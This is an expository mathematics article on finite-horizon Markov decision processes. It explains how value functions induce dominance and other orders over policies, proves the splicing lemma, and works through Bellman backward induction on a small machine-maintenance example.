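# How Value Functions Rank Policies in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes, and How the Ranking Depends on the Reward Function

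## Finite-horizon decision processes and the value of a policy

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which each decision, along with chance, affects the circumstances of the next. For example, an engineer might have to decide each morning whether to run a worn pump for another day. Each decision has a numerical reward, and the usual aim is to make the total reward as large as possible on average. In the finite-horizon version, the number of decisions is fixed.

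The theory goes back to the 1950s. In *Finite State and Action MDPs*, a survey of the classical results, Kallenberg dates it from a book by Richard Bellman. Kallenberg adds that Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games already contained one of the main solution methods, though people noticed this only later. The survey lists applications including routing, queueing, stock control and the replacement of ageing equipment. The model is also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by collecting rewards. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) build their tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* on it.

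A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Given these rewards, every policy has an expected total reward, and we can rank policies by these totals. How far the reward function alone determines this ranking is a subtle question that requires exact definitions.

### The parts of the model

Time runs in steps $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$, where $T$ is the horizon. At each step the system is in one of finitely many states. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) defines a state as holding all the relevant information, meaning that the state and the chosen action together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. If an old pump fails more often than a new one, its age has to be part of the state.

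Each state $s$ has a set of available actions, sometimes just one. The transition probability $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that the system moves to state $s'$ when the decision maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. For any given $s$ and $a$, these probabilities sum to 1 over all $s'$. The reward $r(s, a)$ is the number the decision maker receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the reward and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

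Authors set the details up differently. Chi and colleagues let the transition probabilities and rewards vary from step to step. Puterman and Chan add a terminal reward, or scrap value, for the state in which the process ends, which one can simply take to be zero. They also allow a reward $r(s, a, s')$ that depends on the next state, and then average it away:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, r(s,a,s').$$

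This last step is harmless if only averages matter. It replaces an even chance of 0 or 200 with a certain 100, so it doesn't suit someone who also cares about the spread of outcomes.

A more substantial assumption is that a reward is a single real number. Puterman and Chan give the example of a fantasy game in which one action wins a sword, a shield and a vial of potion. To express this reward in the model, the decision maker has to put a number on each item and be indifferent between any two bundles with the same total. Whoever builds the model therefore settles all trade-offs between different kinds of goods beforehand.

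Maintenance and repair problems are an old family of MDPs. Kallenberg describes the state as usually being the condition of some equipment, and the actions as leaving it alone, servicing it or replacing parts. About the smallest interesting example is a machine that is either working (W) or broken (B) on each of two days, so $T = 2$. On a day when the machine works, the operator can use it gently or hard.

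| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (working) | G (gentle use) | $m$ | W |
| W (working) | H (hard use) | 1 | W or B, each with probability 1/2 |
| B (broken) | repair | 0 | W |

The number $m$ lies between 0 and 1. If the rewards represent a day's output, hard use yields one unit, gentle use yields a fraction of a unit, and a day of repairs yields nothing. Only $m$ varies in the example, which makes it easy to see the effect of changing the reward function.

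### Histories and policies

A history is a record of the states and actions so far. The sequence (W, H, B, repair, W) is a complete history of the machine in which the operator ran it hard on the first day, it broke, and it was repaired on the second day. A policy has to give instructions for every situation that could arise under some policy, including situations that following its own instructions would prevent.

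Puterman and Chan sort policies by the information they use and by whether they involve chance. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, whereas a history-dependent policy may also use earlier states and actions. A deterministic policy gives one action, and a randomised policy gives a probability for each action. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* also distinguish stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, from step-dependent policies, whose rule can change as the end approaches. This distinction matters a good deal when the horizon is finite.

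A deterministic Markov policy assigns one action to each state at each step. For the machine, the action in state B is always "repair", so policies differ only in the actions they assign in state W at the two steps. This gives four policies, GG, GH, HG and HH, where GH means gentle use at step 1 and hard use at step 2. Only GG and HH are stationary.

If the operator can look back at the record, more policies are possible. A machine that is working on day two may have been used gently, used hard or repaired on day one, and a history-dependent policy can treat these three cases differently. With two options in each case and two on day one, there are sixteen such deterministic policies instead of four. But history-dependent policies can't achieve any expected total that Markov policies can't. Kallenberg cites a result of Derman and Strauch that, for any starting state and any policy, some Markov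 policy has the same probability of each state and action at each step.

The machine example shows this. It starts in W, and the operator tosses a fair coin on day one to choose between gentle and hard use, then repeats that choice on day two if the machine still works. On day two the chances are 1/2 for gentle use, 1/4 for hard use and 1/4 for repair. A second operator, who has no memory, also tosses a fair coin on day one, but on finding a working machine on day two uses it gently with probability 2/3 and hard with probability 1/3. The machine works on day two with probability 3/4, so the chances are again 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both operators earn $m + 3/4$ on average. The replacement policy had to be randomised to match the original, and in general it can depend on the starting state.

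### Computing values from the last step back

The value $v_t^\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end, given that the system is in state $s$ at step $t$ and the decision maker follows $\pi$ from then on. The value function gives this number for every state at every step, including states the policy never reaches. For example, a machine that starts in W and gets only gentle use never breaks, but GG still has a value in B.

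Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard way to compute it. It starts just past the horizon, where every state has the value zero: $v_{T+1}^\pi(s) = 0$. For any earlier step $t$, write $a$ for the action that the policy gives in state $s$ at that step. Then

$$v_t^\pi(s) = r(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, v_{t+1}^\pi(s').$$

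The value after the last step is zero because there is no reward left to earn. At every step up to $T$, the value is the current reward plus the expected value of the next state. If the policy is randomised, we compute the right-hand side for each action and average the results using the policy's probabilities. The calculation runs backwards from step $T$ to step 1, so the next step's values are already known at each step.

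This recursion gives the expected sum of rewards as defined, which can be shown by induction backwards from the last step. The direct method is to list every history that can follow from $s$, add up the rewards along each one, and average these totals weighted by the histories' probabilities. Each history's probability is the product of the probabilities of its transitions (and of its actions, if the policy is randomised). The two methods agree at the last step because only one reward remains and both return it. If they agree at step $t+1$, they also agree at step $t$, by the following argument. All histories that start with action $a$ in state $s$ have the same first reward $r(s, a)$, and they can be grouped by the next state $s'$. Neither the transition probabilities from $s'$ nor a Markov policy depends on earlier states or actions, so the continuation has the same probabilities as if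 the process had begun at $s'$, and its expected sum is $v_{t+1}^\pi(s')$. Weighting these sums by $P(s, a, s')$ and adding the first reward gives the recursion, after averaging over actions if the policy is randomised. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to step 1.

The argument also relies on the average of a sum being the sum of the averages. Other summaries of a random total do not combine so simply. Gilbert and colleagues, who study quantiles such as the median, point out that if one picks between two policies at random, the median outcome is not the corresponding weighted average of the two medians.

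Under HH, a machine starting in W survives day one with probability 1/2, for a total reward of 2, and otherwise breaks, for a total of 1, so averaging over histories gives a value of 1.5. The recursion gives the same result. At step 2 the value is 1 in W and 0 in B, so at step 1 in W it is $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 1.5$.

The longer the horizon, the more work the recursion saves over listing every history. *Markov Decision Processes* uses a running example of a room that is either orderly or messy, with a choice each day for seven days between tidying it and ignoring it. Ignoring an orderly room earns 1 and leaves a 0.3 chance of a mess the next day; tidying a messy room earns 0 and always works. For the policy of tidying only when the room is messy, the values on the last day are 1 (orderly) and 0 (messy). One day earlier they are $1 + 0.7 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 0 = 1.7$ and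 $0 + 1 = 1$, and a day before that they are 2.49 and 1.7. The full week takes fourteen such values. Listing the histories could take 64 state sequences from a single starting state, and each further day can double that number, while the recursion needs only two more values.

The other three policies for the machine go the same way as HH. At step 2 there is one reward left, so the value in W is $m$ under GG and HG and 1 under GH and HH, while the value in B is 0 under all four. At step 1 in W:

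- GG: $m + m = 2m$
- GH: $m + 1 = 1 + m$
- HG: $1 + \tfrac12 m + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 1 + m/2$
- HH: $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 1.5$

In B at step 1, the operator repairs the machine at no cost and it works the next day, so the value of B at step 1 equals the value of W at step 2. The table gives these values for general $m$ and for two specific values of $m$.

| $m$ | Policy | Step 1, W | Step 1, B | Step 2, W | Step 2, B |
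|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | GG | $2m$ | $m$ | $m$ | 0 |
| any | GH | $1+m$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| any | HG | $1+m/2$ | $m$ | $m$ | 0 |
| any | HH | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | GG | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | GH | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | HG | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | HH | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | GG | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | GH | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | HG | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | HH | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

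### Some vocabulary for orders

Each policy for the machine now has a list of four numbers, and there is more than one sensible way to compare such lists. Mathematicians have fairly settled names for the kinds of comparison that can result, though writers on decision processes use them a little loosely.

The weakest useful kind is a preorder. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) defines it as a relation "at least as good as" that is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$). Strict preference means that the relation holds in only one direction, and indifference means that it holds in both. If it holds in neither, the two items are incomparable. Incomparable items differ from tied ones because they may remain incomparable after a small improvement to one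 of them, which would break a tie.

A preorder is complete if any two items can be compared. Economists and decision theorists often take completeness for granted, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences.

DTU Compute's *Lecture 9 handout* (2024) defines one policy as at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. This comparison is a partial order on value functions but only a preorder on policies. A partial order, in the strict mathematical sense, is a preorder without ties between different items, and two different policies tie if they have the same value function. In the machine example with $m = 0.5$, GH and HH tie because both have the values 1.5, 1, 1 and 0. Teaching material, including the handout, often uses the term more loosely and calls the comparison a partial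 order on policies.

The tied policies differ in risk. From a working machine, GH yields 1.5 for certain, while HH yields 1 or 2 with equal probability. Puterman and Chan call someone who treats such options as equally good risk neutral, and give the example of a sure \$100 against an even chance of \$200 or nothing. The standard model assumes risk neutrality. A cautious operator would choose GH, but the value function can't explain that choice because it gives both policies the same value.

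"Best" can also mean two things. A greatest element is at least as good as every other item, while a maximal element is one that no other item is better than. For example, suppose one pair of scores is at least as good as another when neither of its scores is lower than the corresponding score in the other pair. Among (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 0), both (3, 1) and (1, 3) are maximal, but neither is at least as good as the other, so there is no greatest element. If (3, 3) is added, it is the greatest element. In a complete preorder, every maximal element is also a greatest element, because any two items can be compared.

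The economist Amartya Sen emphasized this distinction in ethics. In *Reason and Justice*, he calls the greatest element "optimal" and argues that careful reasoning about a choice can properly end with an alternative that is only maximal. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, makes the same distinction for policies. A policy is "non-dominated" if no other policy is strictly preferred to it, and "optimal" if it is preferred to every other. When some policies are incomparable, an optimal one need not exist. Finite-horizon MDPs always have an optimal policy, but this is a theorem rather than part of the definition.

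### From the reward function to a ranking of policies

Gilbert and colleagues compare policies by their entire value functions. Policy $\pi$ is at least as good as policy $\pi'$ when

$$v_t^\pi(s) \ge v_t^{\pi'}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every step } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

In that case $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$. Value functions thus induce a preference relation over policies. The rest of the argument depends on the paper's claim that this relation is "directly induced by the reward function". The reward function enters the recursion that produces the values, and the values determine every comparison, so no further judgement about which policies are good is needed.

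The machine bears this out. Between the two numerical parts of the table only one reward changes, from 0.4 to 0.8. From a working machine at step 1, the policies in descending order of value are HH, GH, HG, GG when $m = 0.4$, and GH, GG, HH, HG when $m = 0.8$. Gentle use throughout goes from last place to second without any change in what the machine does or what the operator can do. (The recursion also contains the transition probabilities and the horizon, so "directly induced" has to mean "for a given environment".)

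A value function can define relations other than dominance. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the value as a utility attached to each pair of a state and a policy, and ranks lotteries over such pairs by their average value. Any two lotteries can then be compared. For example, when $m = 0.8$, "GG from a working machine" is worth 1.6 and "HH from a broken one" is worth 1. The phrase "the order that the rewards induce" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies the relation. The rewards determine both relations through the values.

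The tidying example has two states, two actions and seven days, so a policy's lookup table has fourteen entries and there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ deterministic Markov policies. The reward function has only four values: $-1$ for tidying an orderly room, 1 for leaving it alone, 0 for tidying a messy one and $-1$ for leaving that alone. Whoever chose these four values also ranked all 16,384 policies, almost certainly without considering more than a handful of them.

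Reward values are also hard to choose well. Weng thinks that one can often estimate transition probabilities by experiment, but asks what grounds anyone has for choosing one reward value over another. Gilbert and colleagues add that even a domain expert may find it burdensome to specify rewards, because this means balancing several criteria at once across many parameters. An operator who knows that gentle use produces less than hard use may have no firm view on whether $m$ should be 0.4 or 0.8, and the order of the four policies depends on that choice.

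## When one policy dominates another

At $m = 0.8$, gentle use on both days (GG) is worth more than hard use on both days (HH) if the machine starts working, and less if it starts broken. Neither policy dominates the other, because Gilbert and colleagues' relation requires the dominant policy to have a value at least as high in every state at every step. Checking this for the machine takes four comparisons, one for each state on each day. A problem with $n$ states and $T$ steps takes $nT$ comparisons, and a policy with a lower value in any one of them does not dominate.

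### The order among the four policies

Dominance is a preorder because it is defined by weak inequalities between numbers, and so is reflexive and transitive. One policy strictly dominates another if it dominates the other but is not dominated by it.

GH and HH tie at $m = 0.5$, and GG and HG also tie at $m = 2/3$, where each is worth 4/3 if the machine is working on day one and 2/3 if it is broken. Optimal policies always tie because each dominates every other policy, so *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) treats them as equivalent.

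At $m = 0.4$ the four policies form a chain, which runs GG, HG, GH, HH from worst to best. Going from GG to HG raises only the value in W on day one, from 0.8 to 1.2. Going from HG to GH raises that value again, along with the values in B on day one and in W on day two. Going from GH to HH raises only the value in W on day one, from 1.4 to 1.5.

At $m = 0.8$ the order is a diamond, with GH at the top, HG at the bottom, and GG and HH incomparable in between. GG has the higher value in W on day one (1.6 against 1.5), but HH has the higher value in B on day one and in W on day two (1 against 0.8 in both cases). A slightly higher reward for gentle use would not settle the comparison. The two policies become incomparable when $m$ passes 0.75, where $2m$ overtakes 1.5, and they stay incomparable until $m$ reaches 1, because until then hard use is better on the last day.

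Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain that such gaps arise because policies are compared across different states. In any one state, each policy's value is a single number, so all the policies can be ranked. Two policies are incomparable only when one has the higher value in some state and the other has the higher value in another state or, with a finite horizon, at another step. When a problem has several separate rewards, such as for a transport system's delays and its pollution, two policies can be incomparable even in a single state.

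### Splicing two policies

When two policies are incomparable, a third policy can combine the better parts of each. Take two Markov policies $\pi$ and $\sigma$. In each state at each step, compare their values there and take the action of whichever policy has the higher value, or of either one if the values are equal. Call the resulting policy $\rho$. The splicing lemma states that $\rho$ dominates both:

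$$v_t^\rho(s) \ge \max\{v_t^\pi(s),\, v_t^\sigma(s)\} \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every step } t.$$

The proof is a backward induction. Just past the horizon all values are zero, so the inequality holds. Suppose it holds at step $t+1$, and consider a state $s$ at step $t$ in which $\pi$ has the higher value. There $\rho$ takes the same action $a$ as $\pi$, so

$$v_t^\rho(s) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v_{t+1}^\rho(s') \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v_{t+1}^\pi(s') = v_t^\pi(s).$$

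The middle inequality holds because $\rho$ is worth at least as much as $\pi$ in every state at step $t+1$, and probabilities are never negative, so larger values at the next step can't lower the sum. If $\sigma$ has the higher value, the same argument works with $\pi$ and $\sigma$ exchanged. If a policy randomises, the sum also averages over its actions. When $\pi$ and $\sigma$ are incomparable, each falls below the maximum somewhere, so $\rho$ strictly dominates both.

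Splicing GG and HH for the machine at $m = 0.8$ gives GH. GG has the higher value in W on day one, so the spliced policy uses the machine gently. HH has the higher value in W on day two, so the spliced policy then uses the machine hard. GH is worth 1.8 from W on day one, more than either GG or HH. GG is worth only 1.6 there because it continues gentle use on day two.

Chang (2021), in *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes*, calls this construction policy switching and credits the result to a 2004 paper by Chang, Givan and Chong. Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, call it max-following. They trained robot controllers on simulated tasks, such as putting a box in a bin or pushing a plate, and then used max-following to combine them in pairs for a new task, such as pushing the box.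 Their practical version reconsidered which controller to follow only every few steps. It did at least as well as the better controller in every pair and completed some tasks that neither controller could complete alone.

The same proof works for any finite number of policies. A problem with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many deterministic Markov policies (the machine has four), so splicing them all gives one that dominates all the others. Solving the Bellman equations gives such a policy without listing them all. Two incomparable policies can never both be at the top of the full order, because if $\pi$ fails to dominate some $\sigma$, splicing the two produces a policy that strictly dominates $\pi$. In Weng's terms, every "non-dominated" policy is therefore "optimal" as long as all Markov policies are available.

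Splicing doesn't always find the best combination of the policies it combines. At $m = 0.4$, splicing HG and GH just returns GH, since GH has the higher value wherever the two differ. Combining hard use on day one from HG with hard use on day two from GH would give HH, which is better. Hussing and colleagues construct an example with a much larger gap. It has three policies, each of which always takes the same action, and only one of them has any value at the starting state, a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The spliced policy follows that one and earns only $\varepsilon$, while an optimal policy earns $T - 2$ for any horizon of at least three steps.

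Generalized policy improvement, as *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls it, is similar to splicing but looks one step further ahead. It computes the value of taking each action now and following each of the given policies afterwards, then chooses the action with the highest value. With HG and GH at $m = 0.4$, hard use on day one followed by GH's rule for day two is worth $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.5$, so this method does arrive at HH.

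The value of the spliced policy can also depend on how the operator breaks ties. At $m = 0.75$, GG and HH are both worth 1.5 from a working machine on day one. Breaking the tie in favour of GG gives the spliced policy GH, worth 1.75, while breaking it in favour of HH gives HH, worth 1.5. The lemma holds either way, because it guarantees only that the spliced policy is worth at least 1.5. Small errors in the estimated values can have the same effect. At $m = 0.76$ the values are 1.52 and 1.5, so an operator whose estimates are each off by slightly more than 0.01 may choose hard use on day one and end up with 1.5 instead of 1.76. Hussing and colleagues prove that splicing with slightly wrong values still comes close to the best of the given policies, but the errors can eliminate the improvement over that policy.

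The lemma applies to a single decision maker. King, Fern and Hostetler, in *On Adversarial Policy Switching with Experiments in Real-time Strategy Games*, give an example in which the analogous rule does badly against an opponent. A player who wants to minimise cost picks, at every move, the policy with the lowest worst-case cost against a set of opposing policies. One fixed policy guarantees a cost of $-1$, but the switching player incurs a cost of $c$, which can be any positive number. At the second move the player abandons the good policy to guard against a change of tactics that the opponent never makes. The induction fails because the opposing policy that is worst for a given policy at one move need not be the worst for it at the next.

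### Comparing policies at the first step or on average

Textbooks often give each policy one value per state, without indexing it by step. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, ranks one policy above another when its value is at least as high in every state. A stationary policy with an infinite horizon does not need the index, because the future from a given state looks the same at every step. With a finite horizon, the definition is ambiguous. It could mean comparing values only at step 1, or comparing them at every step by treating "working on day one" and "working on day two" as different states.

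*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes both ways of modelling a finite horizon and notes that they are equivalent. If every step has its own copy of the states, a policy that depends on the state and the step becomes stationary. The textbook comparison "in every state" then covers every state at every step, so it is the same as dominance.

Dominance implies the same comparison made only at step 1, but the converse can fail. The two agree for the machine because a machine that is broken on day one always works on day two, so its day-one value equals the day-two value in W. If repair were impossible and a broken machine earned nothing from then on, GG would still beat HH in W on day one at $m = 0.8$, by 1.6 to 1.5, and both would be worth 0 in B. The step-1 comparison would then rank GG above HH, but dominance would leave them incomparable, since HH is still better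 in W on day two.

The first-step comparison is enough for an operator who commits to a policy on day one and carries it out. Dominance is the safer relation if someone may take over a working machine on day two. Splicing also depends on the later values. With repair possible again and $m = 0.8$, splicing GG and HH using only their day-one values gives GG, which uses a working machine gently on both days and doesn't dominate HH.

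Another approach is to average over starting states. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that the process starts in state $s$. The start-average order ranks policies by

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, v_1^\pi(s).$$

Averaging over starting states gives each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared. If the machine starts in W with probability $p$, then at $m = 0.8$ the average is $0.8 + 0.8p$ for GG and $1 + 0.5p$ for HH. GG ranks higher when $0.3p > 0.2$, that is, when $p > 2/3$.

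| Probability of starting in W | GG | GH | HG | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A policy that dominates another has at least as high an average for every $\mu$. Conversely, a policy with at least as high an average for every $\mu$ has at least as high a value in every state at the first step, because $\mu$ can put all its weight on any single state. Weng's *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) accordingly separates preference "from an initial state" from preference "from any initial state".

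The reward function does not specify the start distribution. For a given machine, the rewards determine that GG and HH are incomparable. Whether GG has a higher average value than HH depends on how often the machine in the workshop starts out broken.

Averaging over starting states can also hide differences between policies. If the machine always starts in B, GH and HH tie at 1, although HH is worth less than GH in W on day one (1.5 against 1.8). Grand-Clément would call HH "optimal" for this start but not "uniformly optimal", which means optimal for all starting distributions. Grand-Clément compares uniform optimality to subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires good play even in parts of the game that the players never reach. The two notions of optimality coincide when every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. If each step has its own copy of the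 states, the copies for later steps must have a positive starting probability too.

### Classes of policies without a best member

Splicing guarantees a best policy only if the spliced policy is available. An operator who sees whether the machine works but doesn't know which day it is can follow only stationary policies, and the deterministic ones are GG and HH. At $m = 0.8$, GG has the higher value in W on day one and HH has the higher value in W on day two. The operator can't follow their splice, GH, because it requires knowing the day.

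*Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space* (2025) defines an optimal policy as one whose value function is the greatest element among the value functions of all policies. The highest values this operator can achieve are 1.6 in W and 1 in B on day one, and 1 in W on day two, but no single stationary policy achieves all three. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026), which uses costs instead of rewards, notes that, in general, the values can have a tightest bound that no policy reaches.

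Tossing a coin doesn't produce a best policy either. Suppose the operator uses a working machine hard with probability $q$, whatever the day. At $m = 0.8$ the value in W on day two is $0.8 + 0.2q$, which is also the value in B on day one. From W on day one, the recursion gives

$$v_1(W) = (0.8 + 0.2q)\left(2 - \tfrac{q}{2}\right) = 1.6 - 0.1q^2.$$

Raising $q$ lowers the value in W on day one and raises the other two values, so no two of the infinitely many stationary policies are comparable.

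A start distribution does single out a best stationary policy. At $p = 2/3$ the best choice is $q = 1/2$, which averages 1.35, slightly more than the 1.33 that GG and HH both average. (GH would average 1.53.) So the best stationary policy can be randomised. When all Markov policies are available, a randomised policy can be best only by tying with a deterministic one.

The missing calendar is a case of partial observability, in which the decision maker sees only part of the state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan studied agents that choose an action from their current observation alone, over an infinite horizon with discounted rewards, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). In one of their examples, two hidden states look identical, but action A is best in one and action B in the other, so no stationary policy maximises the value of both.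 They show that the same conflict can arise between the values of observations, each of which averages over the states that could have produced it.

Another of their examples shows how much reward an agent can lose under the restriction. Again two states look alike. The right action in each gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives $-R$. An agent that always takes the same action receives $R$ at most once and $-R$ at every step after that. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin receives 0 on average. An agent that alternates between the two actions receives $R$ at every step after the first, but it has to remember its last action, so its policy isn't stationary.

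Singh and colleagues respond by replacing the list of values with a weighted average. They base the weights on how often the agent makes each observation rather than on the starting probabilities, which they reject for overemphasizing the beginning of an endless process. They also concede that their definition of an optimal policy is somewhat arbitrary, since they restrict the search to stationary policies only to save computation.

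*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument to function approximation. When a problem has too many states for a lookup table, engineers use a formula with adjustable parameters. Adjusting a parameter to improve the action in one state also changes the actions in others, and the formula usually can't represent an optimal policy. Naik and colleagues argue that "best representable policy" then has no clear meaning under state-by-state comparison, because for nearly every representable policy, another is better in some states and worse in others. They don't see this problem in tasks that end after a fixed episode, where the sum of rewards provides a single objective.

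For finite horizons, that claim holds for the start-average order but not for dominance, as the example of the operator without a calendar shows. The start distribution also matters much more when the policy class is restricted. With all Markov policies available, GH is best at $m = 0.8$ for every $p$. Among the stationary policies, the best $q$ is 0 when $p = 1$, 1/2 when $p = 2/3$, and 1 when $p$ is 1/2 or less.

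A single objective does not guarantee an optimal representable policy, so Naik and colleagues go slightly too far in adding that it does. The values of policies in an infinite class can approach an upper limit that none of them reaches. Many commonly used formulas give every action a positive probability, so $q$ is always above 0 here. If the machine always starts in W, such a policy earns $1.6 - 0.1q^2$, which can be arbitrarily close to 1.6 but never equal to it.

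Some restrictions on policies still leave a best policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) considers policies that must avoid certain actions in each state, and gives Bellman equations for the best values within that class. The splicing lemma still applies because the splice of two policies that avoid the forbidden actions also avoids them. For example, at $m = 0.8$, an operator who may not use the machine hard on day two still has a best policy, GG. Rules that tie different states or steps together can leave no best policy, as happens at the same $m$ when the operator must treat a working machine the same way on both days.

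## Finding an optimal policy with the Bellman equations

Splicing together all the deterministic Markov policies gives one that dominates the rest, but this requires listing them, and even the small tidying example has 16,384. Richard Bellman's method avoids the list by working backwards from the last step, choosing one action at a time. The resulting policy dominates every other policy, including those that are random or depend on earlier states and actions.

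### Backward induction

Gilbert and colleagues give the Bellman optimality equations in this form:

$$v^*_{T+1}(s) = 0, \qquad v^*_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v^*_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

The Bellman equations for an optimal policy differ from the recursion for the value of a fixed policy only in that a maximum over the available actions replaces the action that the policy prescribes. The maximum always exists because each state has finitely many actions. The expression in brackets is the action value $q^*_t(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ now and a maximising action at every later step.

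The algorithm that solves these equations is called backward induction:

1. Set $v^*_{T+1}(s) = 0$ for every state.
2. Starting with $t = T$, compute $q^*_t(s,a)$ for every state and available action.
3. In each state, record the largest action value as $v^*_t(s)$, and record an action that attains it as $\pi^*_t(s)$.
4. Move to the previous step and repeat, stopping after step 1.

For the two-day machine, hard use is best on day two because $1 > m$. On day one in W, the choice is then between GH, which has value $1 + m$, and HH, which has value 1.5. Backward induction therefore gives GH when $m > 1/2$ and HH when $m < 1/2$.

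A third day makes the example more interesting. With $m = 0.6$, the calculation starts on day three and gives the following values.

| Day | Gentle use in W | Hard use in W | Optimal value in W | Optimal value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 1 + ½(1) + ½(0) = 1.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 | 1 + ½(1.6) + ½(1) = 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The best plan from a working machine is to use it hard on day one, gently on day two if it still works, and hard on day three. Each day, hard use gains 0.4 immediately over gentle use but carries a 1/2 chance of a breakdown, so it is better only when the expected loss from a breakdown is less than 0.4. The loss from a breakdown is the difference between the next day's values in W and B. On day three there is no next day, so the expected loss is 0. On day two a breakdown would lose 1, because the machine would spend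 the final day under repair, so the expected loss is 0.5. On day one a breakdown would lose only $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$, so the expected loss is 0.3.

Adding more days at the beginning doesn't make gentle use the best action on any of them. The loss from a breakdown is 0.7 one day earlier, then 0.65, and it approaches 2/3, always staying below the 0.8 at which gentle use would become worthwhile. At $m = 0.6$, gentle use is therefore best only on the second-to-last day, however long the horizon. The best action depends on how many days remain, even though the rewards and transition probabilities never change.

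The algorithm takes about $S^2AT$ operations, because for each of $T$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, it sums over up to $S$ next states. If every state has $A$ actions, there are $A^{ST}$ deterministic Markov policies. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the algorithm takes about five million operations, while the number of policies is $10^{5000}$.

### Why the result dominates every policy

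We defined $v^*$ as the solution to the Bellman equations, and now need to show that no policy can do better. Let $\pi$ be any policy, which may randomise and may depend on the entire history. Let $u_t(h)$ be its expected sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards after a history $h$ that ends in state $s$. This sum can depend on the whole history because $\pi$ may act differently depending on how the system reached $s$. We will show that $u_t(h) \le v^*_t(s)$ for every step and every history.

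Just past the horizon, both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds at step $t+1$, and let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that $\pi$ chooses action $a$ after history $h$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t(h) &= \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, u_{t+1}(h,a,s') \Big] \\
&\le \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v^*_{t+1}(s') \Big] \\
&\le \max_a q^*_t(s,a) \;=\; v^*_t(s).
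\end{aligned}
$$

The first line separates the current reward from the later ones. The second replaces the expected return of $\pi$ from each next state with the upper bound for that state. This bound is the same for every history that leads to $s'$, so the calculation no longer depends on the past. The third line holds because a weighted average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, which is also why randomizing over actions never improves on the best single action.

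The policy $\pi^*$ from backward induction reaches the bound. Past the horizon, its value and the optimal value are both zero. If its value equals $v^*_{t+1}$ in every state at step $t+1$, then its value in state $s$ at step $t$ is $q^*_t(s, \pi^*_t(s))$, which equals $v^*_t(s)$ because $\pi^*_t(s)$ maximizes $q^*_t(s, \cdot)$. A deterministic Markov policy therefore attains the highest possible value in every state at every step.

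The first line of the proof uses the fact that returns are additive, so the expected total reward is the current reward plus the expected total of the later rewards. The second line uses the fact that expectations are monotone, meaning that raising the value of a possible next state can't lower the expected value. Adding the current reward to both sides preserves the inequality.

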